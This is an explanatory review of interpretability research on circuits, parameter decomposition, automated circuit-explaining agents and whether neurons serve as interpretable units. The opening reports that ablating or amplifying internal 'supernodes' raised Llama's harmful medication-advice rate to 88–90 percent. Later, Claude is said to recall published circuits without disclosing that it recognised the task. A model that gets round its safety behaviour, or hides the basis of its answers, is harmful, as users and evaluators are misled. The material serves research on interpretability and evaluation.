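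Researchers know the answer to a question about capitals in advance, so a prompt where they do not know what to expect is a harder case. Arora and colleagues analysed a prompt that gets Llama to give dangerous advice about pills. In their tests, 28 percent of the responses were harmful. Switching off a supernode labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the harmful share to 88 percent, although 21 percent of the responses became incoherent. Doubling a supernode that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised the harmful share to 90 percent. The supernodes in the graph did affect how often the model gave harmful advice, but their labels were less reliable. Removing a supernode labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced the harmful share to 0, although the label suggests that removing it would make harmful advice more common.

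### How the nodes change the circuit

The Dallas circuit looks much the same whether its nodes are transcoder features or neurons, so at least its broad outline does not depend on the choice, though its details do. Llama's graph takes the attention patterns as given, which would leave out the most interesting part of the IOI circuit. Such a graph could show a head copying "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not the S-inhibition heads that kept it from attending to "John". A circuit of whole heads includes that step, but it treats everything a head does as one thing.

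Bushnaq and colleagues object to both kinds of node, arguing that heads do not always correspond to single computations and that transcoders describe the network with functions of a different form from its own. This difference makes it hard to relate a transcoder's account to the weights, and so to predict what editing the weights would do or how the model would behave on unfamiliar text. They propose parameter decomposition, which divides up the weights instead.

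*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists what the parts should satisfy. They should add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any input. Each part should also be simple. An earlier method called APD estimated each part's importance from gradients, ran the network again with only the most important parts, and trained them to give the same output. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

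W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V_c, and writes another, U_c. For example, if V_c is (0.6, 0.8) and U_c is (1, 0), the activation (1.2, 1.6) produces (2, 0). The activation (0.8, −0.6) produces (0, 0), so removing the subcomponent would not change the output for that input. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is 0, training may scale the subcomponent by anything from 0 to 1, and the model's output should stay the same. If it is 1, the subcomponent must stay unscaled. VPD tries random combinations of scalings and also searches for the one that changes the output most. This stricter search is meant to catch the cancelling pair described earlier by removing one member and keeping the other. A separate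 penalty keeps the importance estimates low, so that the explanation for each token uses few subcomponents.

The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 of 38,912 possible subcomponents, and needed 205 for the average token. In the attention layers, subcomponents typically spanned several heads. For example, one pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". A circuit made of whole heads would divide this computation among several nodes. Each node might also take part in other computations, so an explainer would have trouble giving any node a single accurate description.

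VPD also appeared to do better than transcoders when Bushnaq and colleagues compared them by replacing all four MLP layers. VPD lost less predictive accuracy for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. But VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained on each layer separately. With matched training objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, although its performance held up better when the training and test objectives differed.

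A larger problem is that the chosen parts leave out some of the model's computation. The team measured the model's prediction loss with different sets of subcomponents, then found the point in its original training when it had the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
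| Random reductions of unimportant subcomponents | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the subcomponents that the method counts as important, the model predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training. Dictionaries have a similar problem. When researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the modified model predicted text as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute, though GPT-4 and the smaller-compute model may not have trained equally efficiently.

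The decomposition is also less robust than its training objective suggests. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful reductions and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is not at all robust at that point, but that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

If a replacement model reproduces only part of a behaviour, even a perfect description of every node will miss the rest. Researchers can add the missing part back as an error term on each prompt so that the outputs match, but the error term has no label. A graph over the network's own neurons avoids this particular loss.

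### An agent that seems to match the experts

After researchers find a circuit, they still have to explain what its nodes do. Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 for this step. A researcher gives it the circuit and 20 example prompts, and the agent examines each node separately. It can run activation patching, see which tokens a head attends to, and use the logit lens, which converts a node's output into predictions of the next token. It can also look up the position of each token in a prompt.

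In each round, the agent analyses its latest results, proposes several hypotheses and designs experiments to tell them apart. It stops when it considers one hypothesis proven. Claude then groups the nodes by function without running more experiments.

The test used six published circuits of 8 to 64 nodes. Two were for versions of the IOI task, and the others were for comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which box contains an object. Haklay and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose the expert description that best matched each of the agent's, and also measured how well the agent's groups matched the experts' groups. Over several runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 for each node it analysed.

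The agent seemed competitive with the experts, although it usually did not fully agree with them. But a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass, also seemed competitive. The comparison with experts did not show that choosing its own experiments gave the agent a better understanding of the circuits.

Some of the experts' descriptions turned out to be doubtful. In the Pythia circuit, they had labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. They also used 500 examples to test 40 heads that the experts had described as fetching the right object in the box task, and several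 did not behave as described. In both cases, a more accurate explanation would have lowered the agent's score.

Claude could also recall some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the groups, their functions and the individual heads. It included the three heads that detect repeated names but wrongly added two others. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to overlook, because it never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. For the box task, Claude said that it did not know the study but still guessed a procedure similar to the published one. Because these tasks have so few plausible procedures, a good guess can be mistaken for a discovery.

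To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the team mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance on the IOI task hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, and then it dropped sharply. A system that only recited the published circuit would have done equally well at every level of shuffling. The steady performance before the drop is harder to interpret, since the agent may have relied on memory or may have recognised the real pattern despite the noise.

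Comparing only the final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. For one name-mover head, the agent tried prompts about companies as well as people, and concluded that the head works only for human names. This is more specific than the published description, but the agent gets no credit for it under this scoring. The agent also wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could have shown.

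Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that needs no expert descriptions. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they swap the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately, and measure how far the next-token predictions move on 40 examples:

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The team then calculates a silhouette score, which compares a head's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the nearest other group (b). The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the averages.

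| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated systems did better than chance but mostly worse than the experts. Groups that scored well also tended to match the experts' groups, except in the Pythia circuit, where the correlation was close to zero. The measure tests only the grouping, so the name movers would score equally well if the agent described them as punctuation detectors. It could also separate heads that do the same job in different layers, if each head's weights suit only its own layer. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

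### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues dealt with recall and doubtful references by using circuits whose functions they knew in advance. They started from an existing set of small transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs and then retrained to make their weights more like those of ordinary models. Each node implements a known step of its program, so there is a correct description of its function. The benchmark has 84 circuits and 163 nodes. It leaves out two IOI circuits because an agent might know them from the literature.

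Their agent, HYVE, has to assign each node one of five roles:

- An indicator detects a property of one input.
- A mapper transforms one input into another value.
- A combiner merges several signals.
- An aggregator summarises information from many positions.
- A router copies information from one position to another.

The agent also has to describe each node's function and work out what the whole circuit does. It observes a node, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three attempts in all. It sees the five roles only at the end, so they do not influence its hypotheses.

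In one circuit, the model calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "c, x, a", the correct outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that an MLP block in the first layer produced very different outputs for "x" than for other tokens, and proposed that the block detects "x". When HYVE replaced the block's output for "x" with its output for another token, the model's answer moved almost to what it would have been without the "x". HYVE correctly classified the block as an indicator.

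Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models. The results in the table use the lower of two language models' grades for each description. People rated the plans for testing hypotheses on 17 of the nodes.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of node descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
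| Correct description of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The figures for correct roles are less impressive than they look, because an agent can get most roles right by guessing from the node's type. In this benchmark, every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP block has one of the other three roles. An agent that ran no experiments and always chose the most common role for each type, aggregator for heads and mapper for MLP blocks, would be right on 104 of the 163 nodes, or 64 percent. Qwen's 67 percent is only slightly better than that, and Claude's 79 percent is about 15 points better.

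The task descriptions are also weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because the agent receives five examples of the model's inputs and outputs and could work out the task from those. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, with both running on the same Claude model. Both described the task correctly 77 percent of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model. The descriptions of individual nodes are a better test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

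Most failures came after the agent had formed a hypothesis. Human raters found that the three proprietary models' hypotheses almost always followed from the agent's observations, scoring them 1.94 out of 2 on average. Qwen averaged 1.41 and often added details it had not observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans often tested only part of the hypothesis. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, which newer models or better tools may well prevent.

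Poor test design is harder to fix, because a weak test can confirm a wrong explanation. Claude's hypotheses passed its own tests more often than any other model's, but its node descriptions still scored only 0.58. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Claude's score fell only to 0.51 and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.46 to 0.45, so the tests helped but missed most of the mistakes.

The team also tried HYVE on a ten-node circuit that an ordinary model, Llama-3-8B, uses to add three numbers. The study describing this circuit appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the three models that wrote the descriptions. Human raters judged 8 of Claude's descriptions correct and 2 partly correct. GPT-5.4 had 6 correct, 3 partly correct and 1 wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, had only 1 correct and 7 wrong. It often treated a node as a cause because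 the logit lens showed the answer there, even though interventions showed that the node had little effect.

### Whether the nodes or the agents are at fault

Each node in Khan and colleagues' benchmark implements a known step of a program, but the agents still described the nodes poorly. The fault therefore lies mostly in how the agents designed, ran and interpreted their tests, rather than in the nodes. The Llama-3-8B circuit also suggests that the explainer matters, because all three models received the same ten nodes and the number of correct descriptions ranged from 1 to 8. That is a much larger effect than Paulo and colleagues found when they changed the explainer for single dictionary features. Explaining a circuit may depend more on the explainer because the agent has to design experiments as well as summarise examples, though this is only one circuit.

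The nodes in the published circuits that Haklay and colleagues used probably cause some of the trouble. A head that attends to the previous token 42 percent of the time has no accurate short description as a whole, possibly because computations span several heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues found. But on the box task, the experts' groups scored 0.17 and the agent's groups of the same heads scored −0.13, so better explanations were possible without changing the nodes. None of these studies kept the agent the same and varied the nodes, by having it explain the same behaviour through whole heads, dictionary features and subcomponents of the weights.

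## The case for the network's own neurons

Neurons are already part of the network, so nobody has to train a second model to find them, and together they account for everything an MLP block computes. Researchers gave up these advantages because most neurons seemed to have no single meaning. In 2026 several groups reconsidered that choice. Some argued that neurons have clearer meanings than earlier tools could detect, and others found that learned dictionaries often reproduced the neurons they were meant to replace.

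The most widely discussed argument is Cammarata's essay of 15 October 2026, which he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who now works at the AI start-up Goodfire, helped to establish the view he rejects in the essay. He co-authored *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that presented superposition in an image model, and started OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL.

### Another look at the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata re-examined the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, looked for one thing the images might share, and settled on a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times. It responds to V-shaped flames too, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped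 Prove AI*. "V shape" is shorter than "cats or cars" and fits more of the evidence, because the old description covers neither flames nor pool tables. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline shared by different objects.

The evidence for superposition in this network also included a circuit. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of those neurons for later layers to read, much as the sums in the earlier example recover five concepts from two neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real network was a mistake, though superposition could still exist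 elsewhere.

In the same model, Gorton found that a sparse autoencoder split a double-curve neuron mainly into single curves, which seems to be evidence against using neurons as the units. But an autoencoder might be able to split a neuron's activations even if the network doesn't use the parts separately.

Cammarata explains neurons with several meanings as the result of what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something closely related as well, and then something related to that. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily conclude that it responds to unrelated things.

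The superposition account predicts that a network with too few neurons will make unrelated concepts share them, because those concepts rarely occur at the same time. Cammarata expects the network to learn coarser concepts instead, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network would have several for different kinds.

To test this, he retrained InceptionV1 with the kind of architectural changes developed since the original to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but he considers 99 to 100 percent of them easily interpretable in the retrained model. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts. When he retrained the original architecture and tracked its least interpretable neurons, he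 found that they were coming to respond to related concepts as well.

This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because a shortage of neurons cannot explain a problem that disappears without any being added. But the evidence comes from one family of image models, and it depends on what Cammarata counts as easily interpretable.

*Complete or Sparse* (2026), a theoretical paper, takes a position between the two accounts. It treats data as coming from many separate concepts, only a few of which are present at a time, and assumes that neurons cannot have negative activations. The best code then gives each concept its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and otherwise spreads each concept over several neurons in a way that methods such as sparse autoencoders can undo. The theory therefore supports Cammarata on networks with plenty of neurons, but not on small ones.

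*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons specialised in small networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. The data came from 25 artificial clusters, each with its own rule for the right answer, and the networks did not receive the cluster labels. With ordinary ReLU neurons, 16 percent of the active neurons specialised in one cluster. With SwiGLU neurons, the gated kind described below, 58 percent did, and 72 percent of these specialised neurons drew more than half of their squared activation from their cluster. This fits Cammarata's claim that architecture affects how clear neurons are. But 4,096 neurons are plenty for 25 clusters, so the experiment does not test what happens when neurons are scarce.

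### Why a gated neuron has two poles

Cammarata's figures for newer language models count neuron poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and the reason for separating the two lies in the arithmetic of gated MLP blocks, which the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use. A gated neuron has two lists of input weights, w_g and w_u. It computes g = w_g·x and u = w_u·x from the input x, and its activation is

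a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, it turns 3 into 2.86 and −3 into −0.14. The neuron can therefore have a strong activation only when g is clearly positive, which researchers describe as an open gate. In that case a is close to the product gu, and

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

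If g = 3 and u = 2, the two squares are 25 and 1, so the product is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. If u = −2, the squares change places and the product is −6. A strong positive activation therefore needs a large value of u + g, which measures how far x points along the single direction w_u + w_g. A strong negative activation needs a large value of g − u, which measures how far x points along the single direction w_g − w_u.

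Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these two directions are approximately orthogonal. Their dot product is |w_g|² − |w_u|² up to sign, so they are exactly orthogonal if w_g and w_u have the same norm. The poles also have opposite effects, because the neuron adds its output vector v to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when negative.

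An explainer that receives passages from both poles has to describe two nearly independent detectors, so a single short phrase would fit badly even if each pole responded to only one thing. This cannot explain the low scores of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, because that older model's neurons have no gate.

Looking only at inputs can also make a pole seem more mixed than it is. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's output on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so both contributions come from the same pole. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of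 the time or less.

### What the 70 and 90 percent figures count

Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and examined a random sample of 500 neurons. He judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. With a sample that size, chance could shift the figure by about 4 points either way, so the standard for "one main meaning" matters much more than the sampling.

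The better-known figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model released years after GPT-2 XL. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of Qwen's neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller, related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In sets he examined more closely, about 97 percent of units were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small and the figure covers only strong activations. He also reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

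He acknowledges that these percentages depend on the depth of the layer, how far down the activation range the auditor looks, and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to the steam engines of the period, which an auditor could count as one job or several. Some of its other apparent jobs turned out to be predictions that "boat" would come next, which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

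The 2023 figure of 1.7 percent comes from a test of prediction, whereas the 2026 figures are judgements about how many jobs a unit has. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, 1.7 percent is the share of GPT-2's neurons (5,203 of 307,000) for which GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance.

A neuron can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose that, in a passage of 100 tokens, a neuron's activation is 10 on the one token that mentions the Titanic, 4 on ten tokens about other voyages, and 0 on the rest. By Cammarata's standard, the neuron has one main job with a related offshoot. But if the explanation is "the Titanic" and the scorer predicts 10 on that token and 0 on the others, the correlation is 0.62. The explanation accounts for only 39 percent of the variance, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test. A neuron that responds to violins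 and taxes could pass that test if the explanation listed both, but by Cammarata's standard it would still have two unrelated jobs.

The Qwen3-32B result also involves a different model and a different unit. The GPT-2 XL sample keeps the same model, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent did not require a newer network. But the tools and the standard both changed, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

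Better tools matter in some cases. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali suggested the same explanation. A person reading the raw passages would probably have called the neuron polysemantic.

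### Tests in the companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a different model from the one in the audit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups and uses only some groups for each token.

To test how much the model depends on weak activations, the team first removed the weakest 92.2 percent of these neurons' activations on each pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. Tigges and colleagues call the effects on the model's capabilities modest, but a small change in loss can correspond to a lot of training. In Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, a 2.9 percent rise would take the loss from 2.71 to 2.79, a level the original model reached somewhere between 27 and 82 percent of the way through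 its training compute. The conversion would be different for Qwen, but the weak activations probably help the model somewhat.

Next, the team grouped each neuron's strong activations by the role the neuron plays in a circuit. Most neurons had either one role or one whose causal effect far outweighed the others. This supports the essay's general claim but does not confirm the 90 percent figure, because the model and the counting method are different. The team also accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

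Finally, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in three ways:

- From a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- The team switched a neuron off and put simulated activations in its place. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that a simulation could at best repair.
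- A model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 percent figure is the least informative of these results because it comes from a comparison with random text, a weakness that Paulo and colleagues acknowledged in their own tests. The simulation result is more useful because it measures whether the description captures the parts of the neuron's activity that the model depends on. It resembles the stricter test that Bricken and colleagues considered too expensive in 2023. It is also hard to write text that exceeds a neuron's highest recorded activation when working from a wrong description. However, the damage test covers only strong activations, above roughly the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where the descriptions are most precise.

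### Sparse circuits without a dictionary

A neuron can be easy to describe and still be a poor unit for explaining computation if each behaviour depends on thousands of neurons at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by comparing circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is".

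Faithfulness and completeness measure how well a circuit accounts for the model's choice between two words. Faithfulness is measured by keeping the circuit and replacing the activation of every other unit with its average. Completeness is measured by replacing the circuit's activations and keeping everything else. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and scores them equally when every unit is set to its average. If the gap is 3.6 points with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If the gap is 0.2 points with only the rest of the model intact, completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

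Neurons had done poorly in earlier comparisons of this kind partly because researchers had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output as their "neurons". Each coordinate is a sum of contributions from all the neurons in the block, and nothing in the architecture gives it a meaning of its own. By contrast, the block applies its activation function to each hidden neuron separately. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

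Features still had a slight advantage until the team also changed how it estimated each unit's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients (the averaging that EAP-IG also uses), can be noisy in deep models. The team replaced it with RelP, which uses the same linear shortcut as the attribution graphs described earlier and needs only one gradient calculation. RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two computed values. In a gated neuron, for example, g and u would otherwise each get credit for the whole product gu, making the total twice what it should be.

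With both changes, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were as small as the feature circuits. The comparison even favoured the features somewhat, because it allowed the autoencoder's unexplained error to count as a node. The team also got similar results without matched pairs of sentences, which researchers often cannot construct for behaviour they don't yet understand.

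These results remove one of the main reasons for training a dictionary before tracing a circuit. They do not show that people can describe the 200 neurons, since a small circuit can still consist of puzzling neurons. Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, but the same paper also reports small groups of neurons for each step of the Dallas question, and steering those groups changed the model's answer.

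### Neurons inside the transcoders

Most neurons' activations are never exactly zero, which makes neurons hard to compare with sparse features. A simple remedy is to keep only the strongest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. The MLP block then has the same form as a TopK dictionary, with the neurons' output vectors as its directions. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Ye and colleagues found in 2025 that neurons with such a threshold can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked what transcoders add.

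Replacing a layer's full MLP with roughly its 50 strongest poles gave a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, which is worse than always returning the average output. With a linear map trained to correct the pruned output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence from the original model's predictions than the transcoders did, although the neurons' FVU remained much higher. Further terms reduced the FVU but not the KL divergence.

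Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison probably gives the neurons an advantage, because its linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence and transcoders usually are not. Parameter decomposition benefited from a similar mismatch when it was compared with transcoders.

Shabalin and Piotrowski took every feature in 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for a neuron pole with similar input and output directions. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output cosines both exceeded a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

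In late layers, these features accounted for over half of all feature activations. They made up a much smaller share of the dictionaries, but on average each was active more than ten times as often as other features. In the Gemma family, their share of late-layer activations rose from 57.9 percent in the smallest model to 82.8 percent in the largest. The transcoders stayed the same size while the number of neurons grew, so this rise does not mean that larger models have cleaner neurons.

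A neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, and the neuron's activation predicted very well when the feature would be active. Such a feature looks much like a neuron with its weaker activations removed. This may explain part of the advantage dictionary features had in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, since testing a feature would then leave out many of the passages that make the neuron hard to describe.

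To find out which features depend on chance, the two researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, and the researchers counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recurred | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
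| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

The largest transcoder had 1 million features, but only about 22,000 of them recurred in a second training run, close to the layer's 20,480 neuron poles. Making the dictionary larger therefore added few recurring features. In another experiment, many features in TopK transcoders that did not match neurons stayed close to their random starting directions. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the active features moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

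Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the original MLP. The Jacobian measures how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so functions with similar Jacobians respond similarly to small changes. On a scale where 1 is perfect alignment, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3 in the same layer of Gemma. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the others together scored about 0.05. By this measure, the features that did not match neurons added almost nothing to how well the transcoder approximated the MLP, and even the full transcoder did not approximate it closely.

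Interventions gave similar results for arithmetic. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The researchers found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Other features wrote to the same part of the residual stream but had no strong effect on the answers.

### Where neurons do worse

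Neuron features are rare in early layers and become common only about halfway through the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make copying them less useful during training, though the result also depends on how the transcoder is initialized and trained. Their evidence for using neurons as units comes mainly from late layers.

Neurons also do worse than transcoder features when the test includes weak activations. The researchers had a scorer distinguish passages that activate one unit from passages that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further when the passages came from the whole activation range. Cammarata says weak activations tend to bring in related offshoots, and Tigges and colleagues' descriptions are also least precise for these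 activations.

Transcoders show their clearest advantage on bigrams, which are particular pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 bigrams from web text and chose the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each. The passage that activated the unit most strongly contained the right bigram for 75.6 percent of the transcoder features and close to 0 percent of the neurons. Yet the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988 at detecting the bigrams, so a high detection score does not show that a neuron represents the bigram.

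Having more neurons may reduce this disadvantage. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, an MoE model with many more neurons, individual neurons matched the bigram in 20.1 percent of cases. This fits the theory in *Complete or Sparse* that concepts get their own neurons once the network has enough.

Even some ordinary concepts have no dedicated neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, and none represented only "red". The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that represented only that concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that a dictionary can separate their meanings, but they are unsure whether the original model represents these features as units. Their quantitative interpretability tests did not use human raters.

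### What the critics dispute

Before the companion paper came out, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The companion paper's tests partly address the charge that it was a hunch, since the paper's descriptions predict activations and can stand in for some of a neuron's effects.

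Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he found the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Cammarata already concedes in the essay that the percentages depend on the definition. He included a rough number because early reviewers wanted one, but he thinks why things share a neuron matters more than how many an auditor counts.

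That answer is reasonable only if a test can show that two things are unrelated. Cammarata writes that a neuron's meanings sit together because they are similar from the network's point of view. If sharing a neuron were enough to prove such similarity, no neuron could count as an arbitrary mixture. The V-shape description avoids this problem because anyone can test it on new images. Watching neurons during training is another independent check, since superposition would let a neuron add an unrelated concept at any point. A theme found after reading a list of passages is weaker evidence until it predicts something new.

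Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is compatible with the audit, because someone could know the main function of 90 percent of a model's neuron poles without being able to explain how they produce an answer. Similarly, labels for "Dallas" and "Texas" did not show how a model reached "Austin".

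Nanda's other objection is about this gap. He worries that a researcher might understand part of what each neuron does but be unable to guarantee that the picture is complete. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Nobody could check every combination by hand. The 20,480 poles in a single layer of Gemma 3 4B form about 210 million pairs, before counting larger groups or other layers.

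This seriously limits what neuron descriptions can guarantee, but it is not a reason to prefer a dictionary, which usually has more units and therefore more combinations. Researchers would have to trace which combinations later layers respond to, whichever kind of unit they choose. Cammarata expects this to get easier as the work goes on, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a jigsaw puzzle. He calls it highly speculative that this could be most of what interpretability needs.

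## The case for free-text descriptions of activations

Researchers have to divide up the network before they can explain neurons, dictionary features or circuits. Some skip that step by training a language model to describe a whole activation in ordinary text, or to answer questions about it. They judge the model by whether its descriptions and answers are correct. If an activation combined a direction for dogs with one for taxes, such a model could mention both topics without anyone having to find the directions first.

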